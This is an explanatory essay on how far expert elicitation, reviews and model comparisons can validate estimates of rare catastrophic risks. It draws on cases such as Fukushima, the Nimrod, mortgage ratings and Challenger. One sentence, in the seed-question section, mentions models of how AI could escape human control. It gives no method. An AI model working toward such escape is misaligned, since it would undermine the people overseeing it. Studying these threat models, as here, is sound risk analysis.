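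In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a group of experts agrees on one distribution. Williams and colleagues describe how the experts receive training, declare their interests and evidence, and give their estimates privately. A facilitator then shows everyone the results, and the group discusses the differences. Finally, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, which is easier than getting them all to change their minds.

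In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts also make private estimates and discuss the results, but they then revise their estimates privately and the analyst averages them. The experts can therefore learn from one another without having to agree. Organisers can also add seed questions and use the answers to weight each expert's estimates by performance.

Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it also has risks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, list dominant personalities, groups that become overconfident or polarised, and people who hide their true views or fail to share what only they know. Having experts revise their estimates privately, as in IDEA, reduces the pressure to conform, but a persuasive colleague who is wrong can still influence them.

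Williams and colleagues used the same ten seed questions and three specialists in motor neurone disease to compare SHELF, the classical model and equal weights. All three methods generally did better than the individual experts. SHELF came first on two measures of accuracy and the classical model on the third. With only three experts and ten seeds, this is weak evidence about which method is best. The experts had also answered the seeds alone before discussing them for SHELF, so they had more time to think by the time they gave their SHELF answers.

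The study shows how much performance weights can depend on the choice of seed questions. The classical model gave Expert 1 no weight and the other two experts 52% and 48%. Expert 1 had differed most from the others on four seeds that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four seeds, Expert 1 would have received 45%, the largest share. The full set of seeds may have measured the experts' comfort with an unfamiliar scale as much as their knowledge of the disease.

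Combining experts' opinions cannot correct a mistake they all share. On two of the ten seed questions, every expert and every method overestimated the answer. Williams and colleagues also cite a study that found correlations of 0.67 or more between experts in 93% of the elicitations it tested. Under the formula for correlated models, if every pair of experts had errors correlated that strongly, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1.5 independent experts.

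### The target has no close relative

Seed questions are useful only if experts who do well on them also do well on the target question. Researchers have found that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field, so organisers take seed questions from that field. The finding also suggests that an expert who judges uncertainty well for familiar reactor faults may not do so for a kind of accident that nobody has seen.

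Cooke and Goossens argue that any question suitable for expert judgement must have relevant theories and measurements, and that these can supply seed questions. This is reasonable for many scientific questions. Researchers don't give people toxic doses to measure a substance's toxicity, for example, but they do have measurements on animals. If no suitable seeds exist, Cooke and Goossens advise the organiser to give up on performance weighting and settle for a more modest aim, such as a survey of opinion. The hardest cases are those where seeds exist but their relevance is itself a matter of judgement.

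In the study of motor neurone disease, experts were asked to estimate how well a new diagnostic test would work. They had helped to collect all the data on that test, so the organisers wrote seed questions about existing methods of diagnosis instead. An expert could judge those methods very well and still be too optimistic about the new test, particularly since two of the three experts had helped to write the grant application for its trial.

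In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, Barons and Aspinall (2019) had a larger gap between their seed questions and their forecast. In 2018 they asked ten specialists how much food prices would change by June 2020 if Britain left the European Union. The seed questions were about past changes in food prices, all from when Britain was a member, and the paper describes Britain's departure as having no parallel in modern history. The weighted panel predicted a rise of about 22% if Britain left without a deal, with a 90% range from 1% to 52%. The forecast was never tested, because Britain left in January 2020 under an agreement that kept its trading arrangements unchanged until the end of that year.

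Cooke and Goossens describe one study in which the answers to the target questions later became known. Five staff of a Dutch investment firm gave ranges for 16 office-rent indices, used as seeds, and for the rents of properties the firm managed. On the seeds alone, the performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.33 and the simple average 0.06. A year later, when the actual rents brought the total to 31 questions, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005. This is encouraging, but the second calculation used the target questions both to set the weights and to test them. The seeds and targets were also both Dutch rents over the same period, so the experts needed similar skills for both.

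Seed questions can test whether an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, but not whether events she considers 1 in 100,000 are really that rare. As with accident records, there are far too few comparable cases. Nuclear analysts partly avoid this problem by asking experts about physical quantities, such as how fast particles settle, and using event trees to combine the answers. Seed questions can then test some of the inputs, but not whether the tree includes every important accident. They also would not show whether a model of how AI could escape human control includes every important route.

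A poor result on seed questions is more informative than a good one. If an expert's ranges are far too narrow in the part of the field she knows best, there is little reason to trust her ranges on less familiar questions. A good result shows only that an expert can judge questions for which evidence exists.

### What would show that skill transfers

The most direct evidence would come from target questions whose answers eventually become known. An organiser could set the experts' weights in advance, so that nobody could adjust the method afterwards, and compare the weighted combination with a simple average once the answers are known. But the questions answered soonest are usually the ones most like past experience, so success on them would not prove that the weighting improves estimates for very rare events.

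A more demanding test would use questions that are progressively less similar to the seed questions. The organiser could set weights with questions about ordinary pump failures, then test them on failures during floods and on failures in another industry. There would be some reason to extrapolate further if the weighted combination kept its advantage as the questions became less familiar, but if the advantage shrank quickly, performance weights would deserve little trust on a target that doesn't closely resemble any seed question.

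Control room simulators are a practical place to test this. In a study like the one at Halden, an organiser could weight analysts by how well they predicted crew errors in the ordinary emergencies, then check whether the same analysts did best on the harder versions. They might not, because the false readings in the harder versions test a crew's judgement in ways the ordinary emergencies do not.

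Such a test would need many panels, preferably run by people with no stake in the method. If performance weighting does better in about four panels out of five, as it did in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, about 20 new panels would probably be enough to detect the advantage. If it does better in only three out of five when the questions are unfamiliar, the test would need about 200 panels, more than four times the number in the original Delft database.

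## Where have models that passed such checks failed?

Nobody has measured how often standards, reviews, model comparisons and expert judgement miss serious errors. The best-documented misses come from official inquiries after disasters. These cases are a biased sample, because there is no inquiry when a check prevents a disaster, so we can't use them to estimate a failure rate. They can still show which kinds of error get through and whether people carried out the check properly, which matters because a badly done review is poor evidence against reviewing.

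### The tsunami standard at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reports in *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* that the water reached 14 to 15 metres above its reference sea level around the main buildings, where it stood 4 to 5 metres deep. The flooding disabled all but one of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators, and three reactors melted down.

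TEPCO had prepared the plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, a height it calculated using a professional standard, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). Analysts start with earthquakes known to have caused tsunamis along the coast. They model each one as a slipping fault, vary the fault's position, depth and angle within plausible limits, and design for the highest wave that results. The calculated heights averaged about twice those in the historical records, so the method looked cautious.

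The margin covered only uncertainty about earthquakes already on the list. The list had no large tsunami earthquake along the ocean trench off Fukushima, because the historical records contained none there. In July 2002, five months after the society published its method, the Japanese government's earthquake research body concluded that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench.

TEPCO tested that possibility in 2008. According to Japan Press Weekly (2011), it modelled a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, based on one that had struck farther north, and calculated waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres. The upper figure is close to the height of the actual waves, though partly by luck, since the real earthquake was far larger. TEPCO did not strengthen the plant. It said it first needed to check the calculation, and it asked the society to study the question. TEPCO gave the regulator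 the results of its calculation four days before the disaster.

TEPCO had some grounds for doubt. It had also surveyed the coast for sand left by a great tsunami in 869, and TEPCO (2011) states that it found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. But the absence of sand from one old tsunami is weak evidence about whether a different earthquake could occur. The society's own experts were already moving away from a single design height. *Research for Developing Precise Tsunami Evaluation Methods* (2007) proposed estimating the probability of tsunamis of different heights, using a logic tree to represent rival assumptions about their causes.

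This was a failure of the standard itself, because TEPCO did apply it. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2016) confirms that the plant's assumed tsunami height came from its method, and acknowledges the criticism that followed. The Society also says that the method became the basis for the tsunami chapter of the electricity industry's design guidelines in 2008 and that reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency cited it, but this wide acceptance did not protect against the missing earthquake.

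The regulator's check, by contrast, was incomplete. Japan revised its guide for reviewing earthquake safety in 2006 and told operators to reassess their plants against it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the interim assessment of March 2008 left tsunamis for the final report. That report was unfinished when the tsunami struck.

Japan's parliamentary inquiry also questioned the standard's independence. It found in 2012 that more than half the members of the society's tsunami subcommittee came from the power industry, and that the power companies had paid for the research. The companies that would have to pay for higher sea walls therefore helped decide how high a wave to expect, though this doesn't show that anyone chose the earthquakes dishonestly.

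### The independent adviser on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct in a bay with no fire suppression system.

Since 2002, British rules had required military aircraft to have a safety case, a documented argument that identifies the potentially catastrophic hazards and shows how to control them. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

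The executive summary of the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. One of them was H73, the fire risk from the hot duct. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed, asked no intelligent questions and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then classified H73 as "tolerable".

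Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident. Investigators who know where a fire started may be too confident about what others should have noticed, but H73 was already on the list of hazards, and a reviewer who read the reports could have seen that it was unresolved. The Nimrod case is therefore strong evidence that people can sign off a safety case without reviewing it, but it is only weak evidence of what a diligent reviewer would miss.

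The neglect also had causes that could recur elsewhere. The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, and the people involved widely assumed it was "safe anyway", so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

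According to the same lecture, a former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate in the first place. Haddon-Cave found that military audits, too, mostly examined the process. He recommended bringing safety cases in-house, giving front-line staff a major role in writing them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the ministry's response and noted that it had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The ministry also agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority.

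### Mortgage ratings that agreed

In the years before 2008, American banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. They divided each pool into layers, so that the first losses fell on the lowest layer and the top layer lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted. They often then combined layers from many pools and divided the combination into new layers, creating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

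Investors relied on ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's and the smaller Fitch. Securities often had ratings from at least two of these agencies, and two top ratings looked like agreement between independent models.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its highest rating, triple-A, in 2006. A Senate subcommittee found that more than 90% of the triple-A ratings on securities backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) from 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk status, so the rating agencies had made the same error.

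The safety of a top layer depends heavily on whether defaults happen together. Suppose a pool holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. But suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each bond's chance of default is 32% if they fall and 2% if they don't. Each bond's overall chance of default is still 5% (0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05). If prices fall, however, more than 20 bonds will almost certainly default, so the top layer loses money about 1 time in 10. An analyst who estimated each bond's risk correctly but assumed independence would understate the top layer's risk by a factor of millions.

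The agencies assumed that defaults were somewhat related, but they had little evidence of how closely. In an early explanation of its CDO method, Moody's acknowledged that it lacked meaningful data on defaults and so could not measure the correlation between them. Its model for rating pools of home loans simulated 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average, and gave little weight to a sharp national fall. American house prices had not fallen steeply nationwide since the 1930s, so any agency that relied on data from recent decades would have made a similar mistake.

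The second rating was also a weaker check than it appeared. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission examined the three agencies and reported in 2008 that none verified the loan data issuers supplied. If borrowers' incomes were false, each agency put the same false incomes into its model. Issuers also paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. They could use the agencies' CDO models to adjust a pool until it barely qualified for the rating they wanted. If a model underestimated a risk, issuers had a reason to put more of that risk into the pool.

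Agreement between rating agencies had some value. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) that layers rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This may be because a second agency caught some errors, or because issuers with weak securities approached only the most lenient agency. Either way, a single rating was a warning sign, but several ratings did not protect investors from the fall in house prices, a risk that none of the agencies had taken seriously.

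Unlike the teams in a benchmark exercise, the agencies did not have to explain their disagreements or publish a spread of estimates. The episode is therefore a fair test of how people use agreement between models in practice, but not of a well-run model comparison. Evidence was also lacking for risk models outside mortgages. Rae and colleagues cite Jon Danielsson's review of financial risk models, which reached conclusions similar to their own about safety models.

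### What managers and engineers thought of the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped. When the first shuttle flew in 1981, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to a news report reproduced by collectSPACE.

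Nobody had tested either group's judgement. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that NASA relied on careful design instead of quantitative risk analysis to make the shuttle reliable, and that a bad early experience had strengthened this preference. A former NASA safety official recalled that, during the Apollo programme, General Electric had calculated a less than 5% chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them back. Six Apollo crews then did it, so NASA had some reason to distrust such estimates, but it had no better method for producing its own.

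Past launches offered a rough test of the managers' estimate. A safety officer at the launch site had studied almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The managers' estimate implied that the shuttle was 4,000 times safer than the average rocket. Some of the earlier failures happened on the first few flights of new designs, and managers could argue that NASA took more care with a crew on board. But seed questions about past launches might have shown how little of the difference they could justify.

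*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA analysts later used the latest PRA of the shuttle and lessons from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at important points back to the first flight. According to collectSPACE, they put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. By these figures, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

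The retrospective figure also comes from a model, and the flight record gives it limited support. If it is right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵, or about 7%. On the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance was 79%. With the loss on the 25th flight included, the record is about equally likely on either estimate, at roughly 0.7% for the retrospective figure and 0.8% for the engineers'. On the managers' estimate, it is about 0.001%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the managers' estimate, which makes it at least 700 times less likely than the other two do, but it can't show whether the true risk was nearer 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

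The Challenger case shows how far informed people in one organisation can disagree when no one has to justify a number. It isn't evidence against testing experts, since NASA didn't test them. The engineers also knew that O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, which the design had not allowed for, and the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in such cold weather.

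### Counting core melts

A single disaster can show how a particular check failed, but not whether a whole industry's risk estimates are too low. Critics have tried to test the nuclear industry's estimates by counting accidents worldwide.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the fullest calculation. He counts eight commercial reactors that had suffered core damage by the end of 2012, after 15,247 reactor-years of operation, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. The eight are three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. By contrast, the manufacturer Areva estimated 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for its EPR reactor, or about one in 1.4 million reactor-years. The estimates for Westinghouse's AP1000 and the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India are lower still.

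Raju then asks how likely it is that the true frequency is as low as a manufacturer claims. He treats accidents as independent and begins with every frequency equally likely. If the claimed frequency is λ, and n accidents have happened in T reactor-years, the answer is approximately

(λT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For Areva's claim, λT is 0.011, meaning that the expected number of accidents across all the world's reactors is about one hundredth. With n = 8, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, and counting Fukushima as one accident raises it only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Raju concludes that the record has "conclusively falsified" the industry's claims.

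Other critics reach less extreme figures from different lists of accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and find little or no sign that the industry has learned from its accidents. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, uses a list with eight accidents before Fukushima, including three that Raju leaves out. Duffey (2024), in *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, instead uses records of severe power failures at nuclear and other facilities, and estimates a probability of core damage 2 to 200 times higher than those in recent PRAs submitted for licensing.

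### The defenders' replies

The most obvious objection is that none of the eight damaged reactors was an EPR or an AP1000. Manufacturers claim that these new designs are much safer, and accidents in old reactors can't directly refute that. Raju addresses this objection with a second model, in which the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. Under this model, the probability that Areva is right rises to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is still negligible.

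That result depends heavily on his assumption that safety has improved by a factor of at most 50 since the first commercial reactors. If the accident rate had fallen that far while averaging one in 1,906 reactor-years, today's rate would be about 1 in 24,000, still some 60 times Areva's figure. The assumption therefore nearly rules out the claimed improvement before any accident data are considered. An improvement by a factor of several hundred may be implausible, but that is an engineering judgement that a count of past accidents can't prove.

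A fairer test would compare old reactors with estimates from their own time. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of core damage at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It studied American plants, so applying its figure to reactors worldwide is only a rough test. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76. The table gives the chance of having at least as many accidents as actually happened, for four ways of counting.

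| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| Every reactor on Raju's list | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |
| The same list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 24 |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 6 |

How bad the record is for the PRAs therefore depends on which accidents are counted and how. Raju wants to count Fukushima's reactors separately because each adds its own years of operation to the total. That is right for an average rate, but his formula assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. There is also a case for leaving out the French accidents, which damaged only part of the core (about 50 kilograms of fuel melted in 1969) in gas-cooled reactors unlike those in most PRAs. Leaving out Chernobyl because its design was very different from Western ones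 is harder to defend, since a critic can reasonably say that every accident looks exceptional afterwards. Leaving it out would also require subtracting the years of operation of similar reactors, which would make the last row's result less favourable to the PRA.

Defenders also say that critics compare the accident record with estimates that were never meant to cover every cause. Lévêque gives the example of the French power company EDF, which calculated a core-melt frequency of 5 in 100,000 reactor-years in the late 1980s, and later one ten times lower. Neither study allowed for earthquakes or floods, so Fukushima, which a flood caused, doesn't contradict them. But this defence doesn't help people who relied on the estimates. A major European study of energy costs used EDF's earlier figure to calculate the expected cost of nuclear accidents, as if it covered every cause. The defence also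 doesn't apply to the EPR and AP1000 reactors, because their manufacturers say their estimates include external hazards.

Between Raju's count and the end of 2024, the world's reactors ran for roughly another 5,000 reactor-years without a core melt, a better record than the critics' rates would predict. The chance of such a record is about 7% at Raju's rate and about 26% at Rose and Sweeting's. Reactors may have become safer after Fukushima, or the world may have been somewhat lucky.

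Raju also takes foreign suppliers' refusal to accept liability for accidents as a sign that they do not believe their own figures. Indian law made suppliers potentially liable for up to about 25 billion rupees in total, but at the accident frequency claimed for Kudankulam, the expected cost would be only 2,500 rupees a year. The refusal is some evidence, but a company might also refuse because it feared that a future government would ignore the limit, which Raju acknowledges could happen.

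His example from aviation avoids the objection about old designs, because the prediction and the failures concerned the same battery in the same aircraft. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its new 787 airliner would give off smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000, so the record refutes the estimate.

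### Where the inputs held up

Many of a PRA's inputs can be tested, and they have been more accurate than its totals. A hundred plants that each lost outside electricity once in 20 years, like the invented plant, would average five such losses a year in total. If the true rate were three times higher, a few years of records would reveal it. Crews also test backup generators regularly, so the industry soon has records of thousands of attempted starts.

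Idaho researchers made this kind of comparison for the NRC, using reports from US plants between 1987 and 1995. In a 1999 study, they found that initiating events were mostly less frequent than assumed in earlier PRAs, including those in NUREG-1150, so these inputs had been conservative. Many failure rates in American PRAs now come from such records, so a close match between the two would partly reflect shared data.

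Accurate inputs do not guarantee an accurate result. Records of generator tests would have given a good estimate of how often one generator at Fukushima failed to start. Raju points out that if each of the 13 generators had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 together would be about 1 in 100 billion. That result would be useless even if the failure rate were exactly right, because the same tsunami reached all the generators. A modern PRA would include common-cause failures, but the usual formulas would not have accounted for a tsunami when none had reached the plant before.

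### Flaws that recur

The most damaging errors were omitted causes, which more careful arithmetic would not have fixed. Fukushima's standard included no large earthquake in the nearby trench, and the rating models barely accounted for a sharp national fall in house prices. Neither included the missing cause as a large uncertainty, so the results looked as precise as they would have if nothing had been left out.

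Assumptions about what could fail together made those omissions worse, for both Fukushima's generators and the pooled mortgages. The people checking the models often made the same assumptions. Japanese engineers all used the same list of earthquakes, and the rating agencies all relied on the same decades of house price data.

Many of the checkers also depended on the people they were checking. Issuers paid the rating agencies, and power companies funded the research behind the tsunami standard. QinetiQ's client was the ministry's project team, which wanted the safety case finished. Dependence can weaken a review even when the reviewer is honest, because a reviewer who expects to work with the client again has little to gain from reading every report and finding that the job must start over. But independence alone would not have been enough at Fukushima, because an independent reviewer who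 accepted the society's list would have approved the same 5.7-metre estimate.

In three of the four cases, an insider had already produced evidence against the approved figure. NASA's engineers estimated the risk to be 1,000 times higher than its managers did, and BAE Systems' own reports listed the Nimrod's fire hazard as unresolved. TEPCO's 2008 calculation was in effect a second model of the same coast. Its highest wave was 10 metres above the design height, so at least one of the two figures must have been wrong by 5 metres or more. The standard did not require TEPCO to protect the plant while it investigated the discrepancy.

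## How much confidence can checks alone give a risk estimate?

The tsunami height estimated for Fukushima, the Nimrod's safety case and the top mortgage ratings had all passed some kind of check, and all were wrong. Anyone who relies on a checked estimate therefore has to allow for the chance that the model behind it is flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to do this with one line of probability theory.

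### Adding the risk that the model is wrong

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives that chance only on the condition that its argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

total risk = (risk if sound × chance sound) + (risk if flawed × chance flawed).

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it were flawed, the chance of catastrophe would be only 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the report was flawed than that it was right.

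In an invented example with less extreme numbers, a model puts the risk of a disaster at a chemical plant at 1 in 10,000 per year. There is a 70% chance that the model is sound, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.0031 per year, and the possibility that the model is flawed accounts for 98% of it. If the model instead gave a risk of 1 in a million and were just as likely to be sound, the total would fall only to 0.0030.

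A flaw in a model could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in general, but when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher. The chemical plant's estimate is less extreme, so a lower true risk is more plausible there. If half the possible flaws only made the model too pessimistic, and the true risk in those cases were close to zero, the total would be about 0.0016, still 16 times the model's figure.

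### How often scientific arguments prove flawed

Ord and colleagues looked in several places for evidence on the chance of a flaw. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. The researchers who counted the retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many papers with serious errors are not retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound.

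Simple slips are more common. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1 to 2% of the drugs they give, even though patients' lives can depend on the right dose. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, and audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88% of them.

These figures differ so much because they count different things, including rounding errors, most of which do not change a conclusion. None of them measures how often risk models are unsound. They are enough to cast doubt on an unsupported claim that a risk is one in a billion, but not to determine whether the chemical plant's 70% should be 50% or 95%.

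A closer case is the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists put the chance that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. It also relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, which was a flaw because nobody would be alive to observe the result if the Earth had been destroyed. The experts who approved the collider missed this flaw, and Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The flaw had not hidden a danger, since their corrected estimate was lower than the original.

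Ord and colleagues sort flaws by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats it, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

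The distinction matters because some checks can find only one kind of flaw. Suppose the chemical plant's 70% chance of soundness comes from a 95% chance that the theory is adequate, a 78% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 95% chance that the calculations are right. Redoing all the arithmetic perfectly would raise that chance only to 74% and lower the total risk from 0.0031 to 0.0027.

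### What a review adds

Suppose that a review team passes 90% of sound models and 40% of flawed ones. Of 1,000 models like the chemical plant's, 700 are sound and 300 are flawed. The team passes 630 sound models and 120 flawed ones, so a model that passes has an 84% chance of being sound (630 out of 750), and the total risk falls to 0.0017. If the team rejects the model, the chance that it is sound drops to 28% and the total risk rises to 0.0072. The review shows which models deserve more trust, but it does not make the plant safer unless someone acts on a rejection.

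A fully independent second team would pass 567 of the remaining sound models and 48 of the flawed ones, raising the chance that a passing model is sound to 92%. If the second team instead repeats the first team's work and misses the same flaws, it passes all 750 models and the chance doesn't change. A real second review probably falls between these cases. In the table, the partly overlapping team passes 70% of the flawed models that the first team passed.

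| Reviews the model has passed | Chance it is sound | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.0031 |
| One | 84% | 0.0017 |
| Two, the second repeating the first | 84% | 0.0017 |
| Two, partly overlapping | 87% | 0.0014 |
| Two, independent | 92% | 0.0009 |
| Five, independent | 99% | 0.0002 |

Even after five independent reviews, the total is nearly twice the model's own figure. Five independent review teams would also be very hard to find. Five estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones under the effective-number formula, and reviewers with similar training may be no more independent than that.

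The value of a review depends mostly on how often the reviewers pass flawed models. If the first team passed every sound model instead of 90% of them, the total risk after a pass would fall only from 0.0017 to 0.0015. If it passed 10% of flawed models instead of 40%, the total would fall to 0.00055. A team that passed 90% of both flawed and sound models would provide no information. The Nimrod's independent adviser, who signed off the work without reading the reports, came close to this. If one review in five were a formality that every model passed, the total risk after a pass would rise from 0.0017 to 0.0020. Nobody has measured these rates for nuclear peer reviews.

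A review still builds confidence much faster than waiting does. If a flawed model meant a risk of exactly 1 in 100 a year, the plant would have to run for about 80 years without a disaster to raise confidence in the model as much as one review does. Without a model, the 3/n rule would require 30,000 disaster-free years to support a figure of 1 in 10,000.

### What engineers can claim for very reliable systems

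Software engineers met a similar problem when aircraft makers began to rely on computers for flight control. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought this requirement reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They worried that nobody could show that a system met it.

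Longer testing brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, they had tested the system for 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and by the 130th, for 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer to find and each matter less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

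Engineers can add other evidence, such as good design practice, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the combination would often fall short by several orders of magnitude. In a 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that this was still true. They said that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that they had not set a fixed number, as some readers believed. They also complained that nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. The main thing they would have changed in the earlier paper was to put more emphasis on confidence, the probability that a claim about reliability is true.

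Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out what a claim is worth when an expert is confident of it but not certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a safety system fails at most 1 time in 2,000 when the plant needs it, and will say nothing more. The worst case that fits this statement is a 99% chance that the system fails exactly 1 time in 2,000 and a 1% chance that it always fails. The probability that it fails next time is then

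0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105,

or about 1 in 95. The result can never be lower than the expert's doubt, however impressive the claim. To support a figure of 1 in 1,000 in this way, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure of 1 in 10,000.

This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. Few experts can give a complete set of beliefs, so the analyst takes the most pessimistic beliefs that fit what the experts have said. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the method's purpose as preventing dangerously optimistic claims.

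The bound quickly becomes less pessimistic if the system can be tried out. One success rules out a system that always fails, which lowers the bound from 0.0105 to 0.0030. After 50 successes it is 0.00057. It can't fall below the original 1 in 2,000 unless the expert also gives some chance that the system has no faults. These results assume that the trials resemble real use and that someone would notice a failure. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example in which progress is slower. An assessor who is 80% confident of a risk of 1 in 100,000 per mission needs 1,000 missions without an accident to justify believing in even 1 in 10,000. Claiming a lower risk with the same confidence would not reduce the risk of the early missions.

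For the chemical plant, the strict worst case is useless, because 30% doubt gives a risk of about 0.3. The estimate of 0.0031 depends on assuming that the risk is 1 in 100 if the model is flawed. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls such an assumption a "backup" claim when separate evidence supports it. He argues that regulators are right to want this evidence, even if it looks superfluous to anyone who is sure of the main claim. It can lower the estimate more than further reviews would. If a containment wall limited the chemical plant's risk to 1 in 1,000 even when the model was flawed, the total risk would fall to 0.0004 without any review, less than half the figure reached with two independent reviews.

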